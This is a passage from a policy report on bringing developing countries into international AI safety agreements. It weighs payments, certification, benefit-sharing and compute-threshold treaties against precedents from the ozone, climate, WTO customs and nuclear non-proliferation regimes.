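Timing therefore matters. Suppose there is an even chance that a company will build such a centre within a few years. The expected cost of the country's absence is then 4.5, halfway between 2 and 7, which already justifies a payment slightly above 4. If the richer states wait until the centre opens, the government can demand nearly 7. Paying early works only if the country stays bound by the rules once it has the chips, so there is good reason to spread the payments over many years.

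### Do developing countries matter to catastrophic risk?

If only a few countries could ever host a dangerous training run, richer states have little self-interested reason to help the rest. There is good evidence that developing countries are marginal. So much of the world's compute is in the United States and China that an agreement between the two would cover most frontier training, whatever Kenya or Brazil did.

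Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan challenged this view in their 2023 paper *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*. The paper is about AI that outperforms the best humans at high-level tasks, can plan, and understands its strategic position. They noticed that most work on preventing a catastrophe from such systems dealt with the United States, China and Europe, and they gave four reasons to look beyond them.

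On **hardware**, they argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could build their own supercomputers or host data centres that foreign developers rent. Either way, those countries' domestic rules would immediately matter to everyone else. This is probably the strongest of their technical points, and the growth of data centres in the Gulf since then supports it. But it applies to rather few countries, and Singapore, which the paper counts as part of the Global South, is one of the richest countries in the world.

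They also point to **human feedback**, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to favour the kinds of answers they rate highly. Much of this work takes place in developing countries, whose governments could regulate it. Their leverage would be limited, because a company that disliked Kenya's rules could hire raters in the Philippines. The three writers acknowledge that their argument also assumes developers will keep relying on human raters.

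One worry about open-weight models is that someone in a developing country could train a published model further and make it more dangerous. This risk is real, but someone in the United States could do the same, and a government would struggle to find the person in either country. Membership of an agreement would therefore do little to reduce the risk.

Their fourth reason is **diplomatic**. Developing countries have often shaped multilateral rules and how those rules work in practice. In the climate talks, many of them argued that a transition to low-carbon energy would slow their growth. In disputes over patents, they argued that public health should come before intellectual property. The paper treats both as cases where how governments described their interests changed the outcome. It then considers what would happen if developing countries came to believe that highly capable AI was essential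 to their development and that safety rules were impeding it.

That possibility gives richer states a selfish reason to care about countries with no data centres at all. G77 members make up a large majority of the General Assembly, so they could block or weaken a UN framework that they thought would slow growth. Others might lose 2 if Malawi alone stayed out, but they could lose the whole agreement if a bloc of more than a hundred countries did. Richer states can reduce this danger by negotiating outside the UN, but the resulting agreement would be smaller and other countries would have less reason to respect it.

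The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* adds that no country can remain unaffected by AI's risks. That is true, but it concerns who would suffer from a catastrophe, not who could cause or prevent one. It gives developing countries a reason to want an agreement, but gives no one else a reason to pay them. Most developing countries seem marginal in training frontier models today, but not in writing the rules. India and the Gulf states may soon no longer be marginal in training either.

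### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose controlling access to markets to give states a reason to join. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that had suitable laws and could enforce them. Each government would continue to inspect its own companies, to reassure states with frontier developers that would be reluctant to show trade secrets to international inspectors.

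The proposal describes three kinds of licence as an example of the standards. A developer would need one licence to train or release a model that used more than about 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and another for the company itself. Data centres with more than about a thousand advanced chips would need a third, and they could not serve unlicensed developers. The two thresholds are fairly consistent, since a thousand chips that each manage 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in about a month.

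Member states would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to them. The model is aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and American regulators can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. The agency does not impose penalties itself, but few governments want their airlines to lose access to the United States.

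In the stricter version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement normally takes political will, and each government hopes another will do it. Here the punishment is automatic, and a government has to act to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, they could set off a series of further exits.

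The threat of lost trade can induce a country to join, as the payment does in the worked example. A country that loses 4 by joining will still join if it would lose 5 in exports by staying out. The richer states get their 7 and pay nothing. But the country is 4 worse off than before the agreement, whereas a payment of 5 would have left it 1 better off. The threat of losing market access can therefore bring countries in on terms that are quite unfair to them.

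The proposal includes some help that would reduce this loss. The organisation could inspect companies for any government that asked, which would save a small state the cost of building its own inspectorate. It would also help countries write and run their rules. After aviation auditors found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. If similar help cut the cost of joining from 10 to 7, the country would lose 1 instead of 4.

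The strict version would still burden countries with no AI industry. Malawi has no frontier developer to inspect, but its customs officers would have to work out where the model in an imported product was trained. Other countries would get most of the benefit, so Malawi has a strong case that they should pay for the work.

Whether the threat works depends on how many states with large markets make it. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking trade to a shared good like a stable climate produces, at best, a coordination game, in which each state's best choice depends on what the others do. If Europe, the United States and China all demanded certificates, almost every exporter would want one. But if only Europe did, some countries might sell elsewhere, and European firms would lose suppliers for little gain in safety.

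The standards needed for a certificate are also far from ready. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions address much the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content it produces. Only the European Union and South Korea also use a numerical threshold. A common licence based on 10<sup>24</sup> operations would therefore be new to most of them.

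### Offering AI itself as the reward

Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues consider a more generous incentive in GovAI's 2025 report on benefit-sharing. They think some states may stay out of safety agreements for fear that the rules will hold back their own AI industries. Frontier states could address that fear by offering them a share of AI's benefits in return for taking part. The report compares this to the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

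States can be offered AI resources, access to AI systems, or money in return for joining. These three forms of benefit-sharing differ in how useful they are to the recipient and how easily the giver can take them back.

Money is the most flexible form of help, since a government can spend it on clinics if it needs clinics more. Access to a model over the internet is much easier to withdraw. This lets the giver enforce the rules by immediately cutting off a country that breaks them, but it also gives the giver the coercive power that the scientific panel warned about. Chips or open-weight models that a country holds itself reduce that power, but leave the giver with little to withhold. Forms of help that work better as incentives are therefore also easier for a powerful state to use as threats.

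GovAI's report describes an even less friendly version, in which a frontier state restricts trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offers to relax the restriction in return for concessions. In the worked example, the state would take 5 from the country and offer to give 5 back if the country joins. The country would end up just as badly off as under a trade threat, even though the offer would look like benefit-sharing.

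Shared benefits are also worth less if the country can get them anyway. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 a month, which GovAI put at 17 percent of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Subsidised access would have been valuable at that price, but prices were falling fast and some good models were already free. A country can now compare one supplier's conditional offer with another's open-weight model. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) stress in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects how AI's benefits spread. If Washington offered access to countries that accepted safety rules, and Beijing offered much the same without them, a self-interested government would take Beijing's offer and stay out of the framework. The incentive works best if the main suppliers agree on the conditions, which is difficult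 while they are competing for customers.

Benefit-sharing might also discourage dangerous competition. A government that expects a reliable share of the gains has less reason to rush its own frontier model into use. But the GovAI report warns that sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect, because a state that was too far behind to compete may catch up enough to try. Sharing can also spread dangerous capabilities.

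All this assumes that countries believe the promise. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, so a finance minister in Ethiopia has reason to doubt a pledge of future AI profits. She might sensibly ask for some of the help before her country takes on costly duties, and the rest in yearly instalments as it carries them out. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that on the present course billions of people, especially in Global Majority countries, risk being left out. Their framework is therefore more about meeting need than winning signatures, and a fund designed to meet need may choose quite different countries from one designed to win signatures.

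### A safety treaty that leaves out the help

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. The condition seems to apply to AI development, not to help for developing countries. Development could continue only if auditors did not find the risk unacceptable.

The treaty would set a threshold of training compute and require government safety institutes to audit any model above it. The auditors would look inside the model during development as well as test its answers. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that the developer paused. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities and report how much compute those customers used. Governments would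 also track sales of AI chips and might allow international inspections.

Auditors would have to make some hard judgements. Britain's safety institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, so letting development continue would mean only that nobody had found a good enough reason to stop it.

Scholefield and colleagues considered three incentives for states to sign: joint research, benefit-sharing and trade. They judged benefit-sharing and trade the most promising, but the provisions they list include neither. They say the treaty needs the United States and China to be effective, and they leave global inequality outside the paper's scope. This makes sense if the aim is to control the few developers that matter most. But the treaty would offer a country such as Kenya only an audit system and some protection from catastrophe, with no money, training or access.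 Their review mentions another group's suggestion of regional safety institutes for states that cannot audit models themselves, and these institutes would be a natural place to add that help.

The number of developing countries such a treaty would need depends on where governments set the threshold. The proposals in the review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A single chip running at 400 trillion operations a second reaches the lower figure in about a month, while reaching the higher one in the same time takes ten thousand chips. A treaty with the higher threshold could concentrate on a small number of very large data centres. If governments chose the lower one, a university in Nairobi could exceed it with one good chip, and Kenya would need its own auditors or access to another party's. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with the same compute, so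 a threshold that starts high may have to come down.

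## How did ozone, climate and trade agreements tie duties to help?

A treaty that promised Kenya help with its audits would also have to settle what Kenya owes if the help comes late or never arrives. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the UN climate convention and a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on customs already link developing countries' duties to outside help. They differ widely in how precisely they define that help, and they give countries different remedies when it falls short.

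### Ozone: ten more years and a fund

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developed countries had to start first. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year could meet each limit ten years later, under the treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*. In the meantime it could increase its use up to that same 0.3 kilograms per person, or 15,000 tonnes a year for a country of 50 million people.

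The extra time did not satisfy China and India, which wanted technology as well. They had more than a third of the world's people, and as those people bought refrigerators, they could have cancelled out much of the reduction in other countries. So in London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which richer members pay into. The preamble they adopted there, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), acknowledges that developing countries need special provision and describes the amount of money needed as predictable.

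The fund pays agreed incremental costs. If a refrigerator factory was going to spend $3 million on new machinery anyway, and machinery that works without CFCs costs $4 million, the fund pays the extra $1 million. "Agreed" means that the fund's board has to accept the calculation. The fund also doesn't pay for the share of a factory owned by a company from a rich country. The experts who estimate the fund's needs take 15 percent off manufacturing costs for this reason, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

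Under paragraph 5 of Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, developing countries' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. A country that has taken "all practicable steps" but still can't comply because the help was inadequate may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties must then consider its case at their next meeting, and until they decide, nobody can use the non-compliance procedure against it. This protects a country that has tried to comply, but the other parties could still conclude that the help was sufficient.

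By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund had approved $4.49 billion in grants and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The approved grants average about $31 million for each of 144 countries over 35 years. The UN's suggested first AI fund might give forty countries a similar amount or somewhat more each, but in two to four years. The ozone grants varied widely between countries because they depended on the tonnes of chemicals involved. Countries that use little of the chemicals got $350 million between them, while the others got $3.7 billion. Some of the money paid for national ozone offices, new laws and training for customs officers, so the fund helped countries regulate the chemicals as well as replace them.

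Once the grace period ended, developing countries had to meet exact limits, such as those on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as less harmful replacements for CFCs. A country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes had to cut to 900 tonnes in 2015, 650 in 2020 and 325 in 2025. It must reach zero in 2030, apart from an average of 25 tonnes a year over the following decade, mainly for repairing old equipment.

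According to the Multilateral Fund, developing countries have completely stopped using CFCs, halons and three other chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent. The fund was not the only cause of this success. Substitutes were cheaper than many people had predicted, and the protocol restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave countries another reason to join.

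In 2016 the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. Almost all parties have met their initial targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). For most developing countries the initial target was undemanding, because from 2024 they only had to stay at or below a baseline that includes a generous allowance for the HCFCs they were giving up. Cuts begin at 10 percent in 2029 and reach 80 percent in 2045. Still, developing countries' use of HFCs started to fall in 2023, before any target applied to them.

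Outsiders can partly check what governments report, because the gases end up in the air. Scientists measure more HFC-23 than the reported emissions would produce, and at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali the parties asked for more analysis of the gap. The parties can also punish a member, as they did in November 2025 when they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members, the first time they had done so.

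Donors and recipients at the Kigali meeting also disagreed about how much funding was needed. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported just before the decision. The parties settled on $695 million, about 57 percent of the panel's lowest figure. Only $360 million of that was new money, and the rest was left over from earlier years.

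Donors had a case. The panel had assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the HFC amendment would join it, and admitted in July that this was optimistic. The money carried over equals about a third of the fund's previous budget, which was $965 million according to the Multilateral Fund's published table. A year earlier, the United States had argued that the fund's board would probably approve little more than half of that budget, according to *An urgent need to reduce emissions* by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. A large unspent balance suggests that countries could not use the money as fast as donors supplied it.

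It doesn't show that they don't need it, particularly with the HCFC deadline in 2030. Cuba and several Pacific islands pointed out in July that a small country has to run an ozone office and train technicians however little refrigerant it uses. The experts confirmed that their estimates for such countries covered mainly fixed and training costs and left little room for anything else. Small states would have the same problem with AI. Barbados, for example, needs someone who can investigate an incident even if it has only three a year.

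### Climate: a round number

Article 4(7) of the 1992 climate convention is much like the ozone clause. Under it, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on how well developed countries keep theirs on money and technology. It also recognises development and ending poverty as developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". But the clause has no notification procedure like the ozone treaty's, so a country that thinks the help was inadequate has no designated place to report it.

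The duties on both sides were also vague. The convention called for developing countries to produce things such as national programmes and reports, but set no schedule for them to cut emissions. Developed countries promised to pay the agreed full incremental costs of many climate measures, an idea borrowed from the ozone agreement. But those costs are very hard to work out for a whole economy. To calculate how much more a solar plant costs than a coal plant, someone has to guess the price of coal for the next thirty years.

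The incremental cost of a clean project can even be negative. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, writes that more than 90 percent of new renewable power projects produce cheaper electricity than their fossil fuel equivalents. A fund that paid only incremental costs might therefore owe such a project nothing, even in a country that couldn't borrow the money to build it.

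In 2009 developed countries promised to reach $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, a round number chosen by politicians, and they later extended the goal to 2025. The OECD describes the promise as applying "in the context of meaningful mitigation action and transparency on implementation". Each side's performance therefore depended on the other's, but nobody had defined "meaningful".

Donor countries asked the OECD to track the total, and it found that they first met the goal in 2022, two years late. *Rich countries meet climate aid goal but face pressure* (Weise, 2026) gives that year's total as 115.9 billion. Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* gives the figures for the next two years. The amounts of private money and the sums for low-income countries are taken from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion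 climate finance goal* (2026), with some calculated by subtraction.

| Year | Total ($bn) | Private money mobilised ($bn) | Total without private money ($bn) | To low-income countries ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 115.9 | about 21.9 | about 94.0 | 11.1 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | 22.9 | 109.9 | 8.4 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | 30.5 | 106.2 | 9.6 |

"Mobilised" private investment is investment that public money or guarantees helped bring in. If it counts, donors met the goal in 2022, two years late. Without it, they met the goal three years late, in 2023, and their contribution then fell in 2024 while the headline figure rose. The poorest countries got 7 percent of the total in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*, and less in dollars than in 2022.

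Campaigners object most strongly to the loans, which make up most of the public money. The OECD counts loans at face value, so a $10 million loan adds as much to the total as a $10 million grant. Suppose a government borrows $10 million for twenty years at 2 percent interest and repays the principal at the end. If it would otherwise have paid 7 percent, the loan is worth about as much to it as a $5.3 million grant. If the lender charges the full 7 percent, the loan saves the government nothing, but the OECD still counts it as $10 million.

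Donors can reasonably reply that a solar plant earns money and can repay a loan, and that lending lets a limited budget support more projects. This argument is much weaker for a sea wall, which earns nothing. According to Stiell, countries at the COP31 talks in November 2026 reinforced the central role of grants and very cheap loans for adaptation in particularly vulnerable countries. That does not change how anyone counts loans.

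Little of the money passes through a fund that recipients help to run. According to Climate Funds Update (2026), the Green Climate Fund had pledges of $10.64 billion from 35 contributors for the four years to 2027. That averages under $2.7 billion a year, or about 2 percent of the 2024 total. Donors can also cancel pledges, as the Trump administration did in early 2025 with an American pledge of $3 billion to the fund.

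In November 2024 governments agreed on a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called on everyone, including private investors, to raise finance for developing countries to at least $1.3 trillion a year. Reaching $300 billion from the 2024 total of $136.7 billion would require growth of about 7.4 percent a year. The total grew by 2.9 percent in 2024, and at that pace it would reach only about $190 billion by 2035. The Climate Action Network's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026) calls current finance very far from the goal and further still from what developing countries need. The first official progress report is due in 2028.

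Missing the 2020 deadline brought no penalty, and Article 4(7) gave developing countries no practical way to obtain the money. They could only complain, or offer less in the next negotiation. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries at Antalya could not agree on the host's proposed pact, but the broken promise is only one of several sources of distrust, so blaming it for that failure would go too far. Cooperation has still done some good. Stiell credits it with lowering expected warming from well over 4°C to about 2.6°C, if countries keep their current pledges. He has reason to be generous because he runs the process, and cheap solar panels surely deserve part of the credit.

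### Customs: each country sorts its own duties

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in February 2017, commits members to make it quicker for goods to cross borders. One provision asks them to accept documents before a ship arrives. Another asks for a "single window", where traders file every document once instead of taking copies to several agencies. Developed members had to apply the whole agreement from the start. Each developing country sorts the provisions for itself into three categories:

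- **Category A:** it will apply the provision at once, or within a year if it is one of the least developed countries.
- **Category B:** it will apply the provision later, from a date that it names.
- **Category C:** it will apply the provision after a transition period, and only once outside help has given it the capacity to do so.

If a country still lacks the capacity when its Category C date comes, the agreement doesn't require it to apply the provision until it has that capacity. This protects the country more strongly than the ozone clause, which leaves the decision to the other parties.

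Members sort their commitments differently. One member has 26 percent in Category A, 43 percent in B and 29 percent in C, all of them now due, according to its profile in the WTO (2026) database. In another profile from the WTO (2026), the Category C dates run until December 2040, almost 24 years after the agreement took effect.

WTO members finished their second review of the Trade Facilitation Agreement on 4 December 2026. According to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026), 89.6 percent of commitments are now in effect, up from 71.6 percent at the end of 2021. Among the least developed countries, the figure rose from 34.2 to 72.3 percent. These percentages come entirely from governments' own reports to the WTO, so they are better evidence of willingness than of shorter border queues. Some members do report large improvements,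 including a border crossing time cut from 72 hours to 30 minutes.

Members' own interest probably explains much of this. A government that speeds up its ports helps its own exporters, so it has some reason to do it even without a treaty. Thirteen developing countries have applied 41 Category C measures with their own money. They may have got tired of waiting for donors, or they may never have needed the help and used the category to ask for it anyway. It isn't clear from the WTO's figures which is true.

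By early 2026, members had made 364 requests for more time, three-quarters of them for Category C measures, which depend on help, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement*. About a third of all Category C measures fall due between 2026 and 2030, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Advance Review of Trade Facilitation Agreement Implementation*. Single windows and cooperation between border agencies have been particularly hard to implement.

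The agreement protects poor countries from blame when help does not arrive, but it does not guarantee that help or oblige any donor to pay a particular amount. Richer members agreed to arrange help on terms that they and the recipients both accept, and a small WTO facility, launched in 2014, supports countries that have trouble getting it. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) reports that in October 2026 several groups of developing countries expressed concern about the facility's future because donor funding is uncertain.

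### Which design worked best?

| | Ozone | Climate | Customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone calculate the cost? | Fairly well, factory by factory | Only roughly | Fairly well, for each measure |
| Did substitutes exist? | Yes for most uses, and they got cheaper | For electricity, increasingly; much less for farming or steel | Not needed, since tested methods already existed |
| Was help earmarked? | Yes, through a fund for the treaty's duties | Only a small part | Countries linked it to particular measures, but no donor had to fund them |
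| What if help fell short? | The country could notify the parties and gain a pause | It could complain | The duty waited |

Ozone has the best record of the three, and it is the only one with a dedicated fund that pays a calculated cost. But ozone also had cheap substitutes, few producers and trade restrictions, and three cases are too few to separate the fund's effect from theirs. Customs reform went fairly well with far less earmarked money, which suggests that a large fund matters less when the duty also benefits the country that performs it.

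Precise commitments seem to matter in all three. A factory either uses CFCs or it doesn't, so each side of the ozone bargain can tell whether the other has delivered. Donors and recipients of climate finance still disagree about whether the donors kept a promise for 2022, because they never settled what would count toward it. An AI agreement that promised "capacity-building worth $3 billion" would invite the same argument. An agreement to pay for a four-person incident team and one Chichewa test set in Malawi would be much easier to check.

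### How AI differs

The ozone precedent fits AI least well on timing. Ten extra years were tolerable because a few more tonnes of CFCs from a poor country did limited damage before it stopped. AI spreads much faster. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A country given a ten-year delay when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would still have six years left.

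AI also has no unit like the tonne for measuring progress. The ozone fund could pay for measured cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists could check the results by sampling the air. If a fund rewarded countries for reporting fewer AI incidents, it would reward those that looked less carefully, because a rise in reports may only mean that a country has started to notice incidents. There is also no equivalent of air sampling to reveal reports that a ministry failed to send.

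General-purpose AI models can also be harder to replace than ozone-depleting gases. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, so a country gives up little by switching, but a narrow AI tool often can't replace a general-purpose model. Most of the extra cost of converting a factory also ended once the work was done, whereas AI testers need salaries every year.

Climate is a poor precedent for nearly the opposite reason, because it may make the AI bargain look harder than it is. Every country burns fuel, and replacing it means rebuilding power stations, transport and heating. Much of AI, by contrast, depends on a few firms. UNCTAD reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control over two-thirds of the global cloud market. The $1 billion to $3 billion suggested for a first AI fund is also only 0.7 to 2.2 percent of total climate finance for 2024.

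The dispute over climate loans could still recur with computing credits. A cloud company might offer Malawi credits with a list price of $10 million. If the company has idle machines, the credits cost it far less than that, and if Malawi has too few engineers to use even half of them before they expire, they are worth less than $5 million to Malawi. A donor government that counted the full $10 million would be doing what critics object to in climate loans.

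Members already knew what good customs practice looked like when they wrote the agreement, and a method that worked in 2017 mostly still works. Governments have no comparable list of settled AI duties to sort. A country that is slow to modernise its ports also hurts mainly its own traders and those who deal with them, while an unreported AI failure can recur anywhere people use the same system. UNCTAD gives an example from ordinary software, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide in July 2024. Waiting until 2040 for a single window is a nuisance, but other countries could hardly wait that long for reports of serious AI incidents.

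### An illustration: incident reporting in three categories

What follows is an invented example, which no government has proposed. Suppose an AI agreement starts in 2028 and requires every member to report serious AI incidents. Malawi might divide the duty like this:

| Part of the duty | Category | Starts | What Malawi needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an office that sends and receives incident reports | A | 2028 | One official and a deputy |
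| Pass on any serious incident it learns of within 15 days | A | 2028 | The same two people and a standard form |
| Require ministries, banks and hospitals to report serious incidents to that office | B | 2030 | A law |
| Investigate causes, and test whether the failure recurs in local languages | C | 2032 | Investigators, a test set and rented compute |
| Collect near misses and share the lessons | C | 2033 | A confidential reporting system that staff trust |

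Suppose the telephone service for rural nurses recommends a dangerous dose in 2029. The nurse complains, the ministry tells the new office, and the office sends a short report to the other members. The office can't yet tell whether the model misinterpreted Chichewa or used the wrong drug guidelines, but the report is still useful because Zambia may be about to buy the same service. By 2032, Malawi's own investigators could find the cause by asking the model the question a few hundred times in different wordings.

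Copying the customs rules unchanged would leave two gaps. First, a country could put every part of the duty in Category C and wait indefinitely, so the agreement would need to fix the first two rows in Category A for everyone. Those rows cost little, and the rest of the system depends on them. Second, somebody would have to investigate serious incidents before 2032. A regional team could do that for several countries at once.

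Each Category C row would need to state how much the help costs and who will pay for it. If the investigators and their equipment cost $2 million a year, the agreement could record which states had promised that money, and from what date, before Malawi's deadline became binding. An independent reviewer could check the estimate and whether Malawi needed help with each item, as the ozone fund's board does when it agrees to a cost. That would make it harder for a government to label a duty it could easily afford as Category C.

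If only half the money arrived, Malawi could use something like the ozone procedure. It would notify the other members, show what it had done with the $1 million it received, and perhaps investigate only incidents in which someone had died or nearly died. The others could then find more money, extend the regional team's work or decide that Malawi could manage. Automatic relief on the customs model would be simpler and easier on Malawi, but it would leave Malawi's neighbours with nobody investigating the failures.

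None of these delays should apply to the states where developers are based. If a company in California learned in 2028 that its model gave dangerous dosing advice in Chichewa, the United States could require it to warn Malawi straight away, whatever category Malawi had chosen for its own investigations.

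## Could the help itself spread dangerous capabilities?

Malawi's investigators would need computing time, a model to test and a good understanding of how models fail. A scam gang, a weapons laboratory or a police force that wanted to read its critics' mail could use all three. If richer states share AI skills, chips and models to support development, some of that help may end up serving cyberattacks, weapons or repression, which would undermine the other half of the bargain.

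The risk depends on how much the help adds to what people could get without it. Governments have argued over a similar problem in nuclear technology since the 1950s, and political scientists have studied it using data from most of the world.

### Atoms for Peace

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) says its purpose was to improve security by weakening countries' incentives to seek the bomb. The agency uses inspections and nuclear material accounts, known as safeguards, to check that nobody is diverting material from civilian use. It also promotes nuclear technology, partly through a technical cooperation programme.

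Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty's members recognised a right to peaceful nuclear technology and agreed to help one another use it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate disarmament.

The International Atomic Energy Agency began technical cooperation in 1958 with short projects that supplied a single instrument or fellowship. In the 1970s developing countries demanded more, partly to balance the agency's growing effort on inspections. Brown and Kaplow (2014) report in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* that by 2010 the agency was spending $114 million a year on 890 projects. About half the money went to nuclear safety, health and farming, including training in radiation treatment for cancer in Latin America.

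Some of the other help was more directly useful for making weapons. A reactor turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, identifies separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium as the two most significant nuclear materials with both civilian and military uses.

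India showed how the exchange could fail. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the reactor's heavy water. India promised to use both peacefully, but neither supplier obtained the right to inspect. Indian scientists separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and in May 1974 they exploded a device that their government called a peaceful nuclear explosive. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not accepted the treaty's inspections either. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but CIRUS kept running until 2010.

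Suppliers responded by restricting the most dangerous kinds of help. In 1977 the IAEA decided to stop assisting with uranium enrichment, reprocessing and the handling of plutonium. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built without American help. The other main suppliers adopted the same condition in 1992.

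### Does civilian help lead to bombs?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, looked beyond the single case of India's nuclear test and collected more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country offered another civilian nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

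In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, he had estimated the chance that a country without a weapons programme would start one in a given year, after allowing for factors such as income, industry and rivalries. One more agreement raised that chance by 11 or 12 percent, depending on which scholars' list of weapons programmes he used. Ten more would roughly triple it. Having a rival multiplied the chance by about nine. The effect of agreements was statistically significant with one list and fell just short of significance with the other.

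A government that already wants a bomb may seek out civilian nuclear help, so the help may be as much a result of its weapons ambitions as a cause of them. Fuhrmann tried a method that allowed for influence in both directions and got much the same result. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to him in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article. Kroenig's own research covered a much narrower set of transfers, such as weapons designs, large amounts of bomb material and help in building enrichment plants. If those transfers account for most of the spread of weapons, suppliers could control them closely and worry much less about training. But Fuhrmann had also accounted for sensitive transfers in his thesis, and ordinary agreements still seemed to have an effect.

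Brown and Kaplow studied the IAEA's own programme using data from 1972 to 2000. They counted projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as finding uranium, making fuel and designing reactors, and looked at whether countries with more of them were more likely to have an active weapons programme. When the number of projects rose from the average of 0.7 to a high level of 4.1, the predicted chance of having a weapons programme in a given year rose from 0.14 to 0.75 percent. For a country like Iran in 2000, a similar increase raised the chance by 12 percentage points.

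A former inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that the IAEA's technical cooperation had developed. Still, they think the influence probably runs both ways, because governments with weapons programmes have good reason to ask for fuel-cycle projects. Their results also partly undercut Fuhrmann's, because once they included IAEA projects in their analysis, agreements between individual countries no longer had a clear effect, at least in the years they covered.

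*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) compares countries with and without nuclear power reactors. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 percent a year, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. Those percentages work out to only four starts in the first group and eleven in the second. When only running reactors are counted, the comparison reverses, with a rate of 0.17 percent for countries with reactors and 0.25 percent for the others. The 0.17 percent represents a single country, Argentina.

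Countries that can afford power reactors also tend to have the industry to build bombs. Miller ran the analysis in nine ways, six of which controlled for such differences between countries. None of the nine showed a clear effect on proliferation, and in seven the estimate pointed towards less of it.

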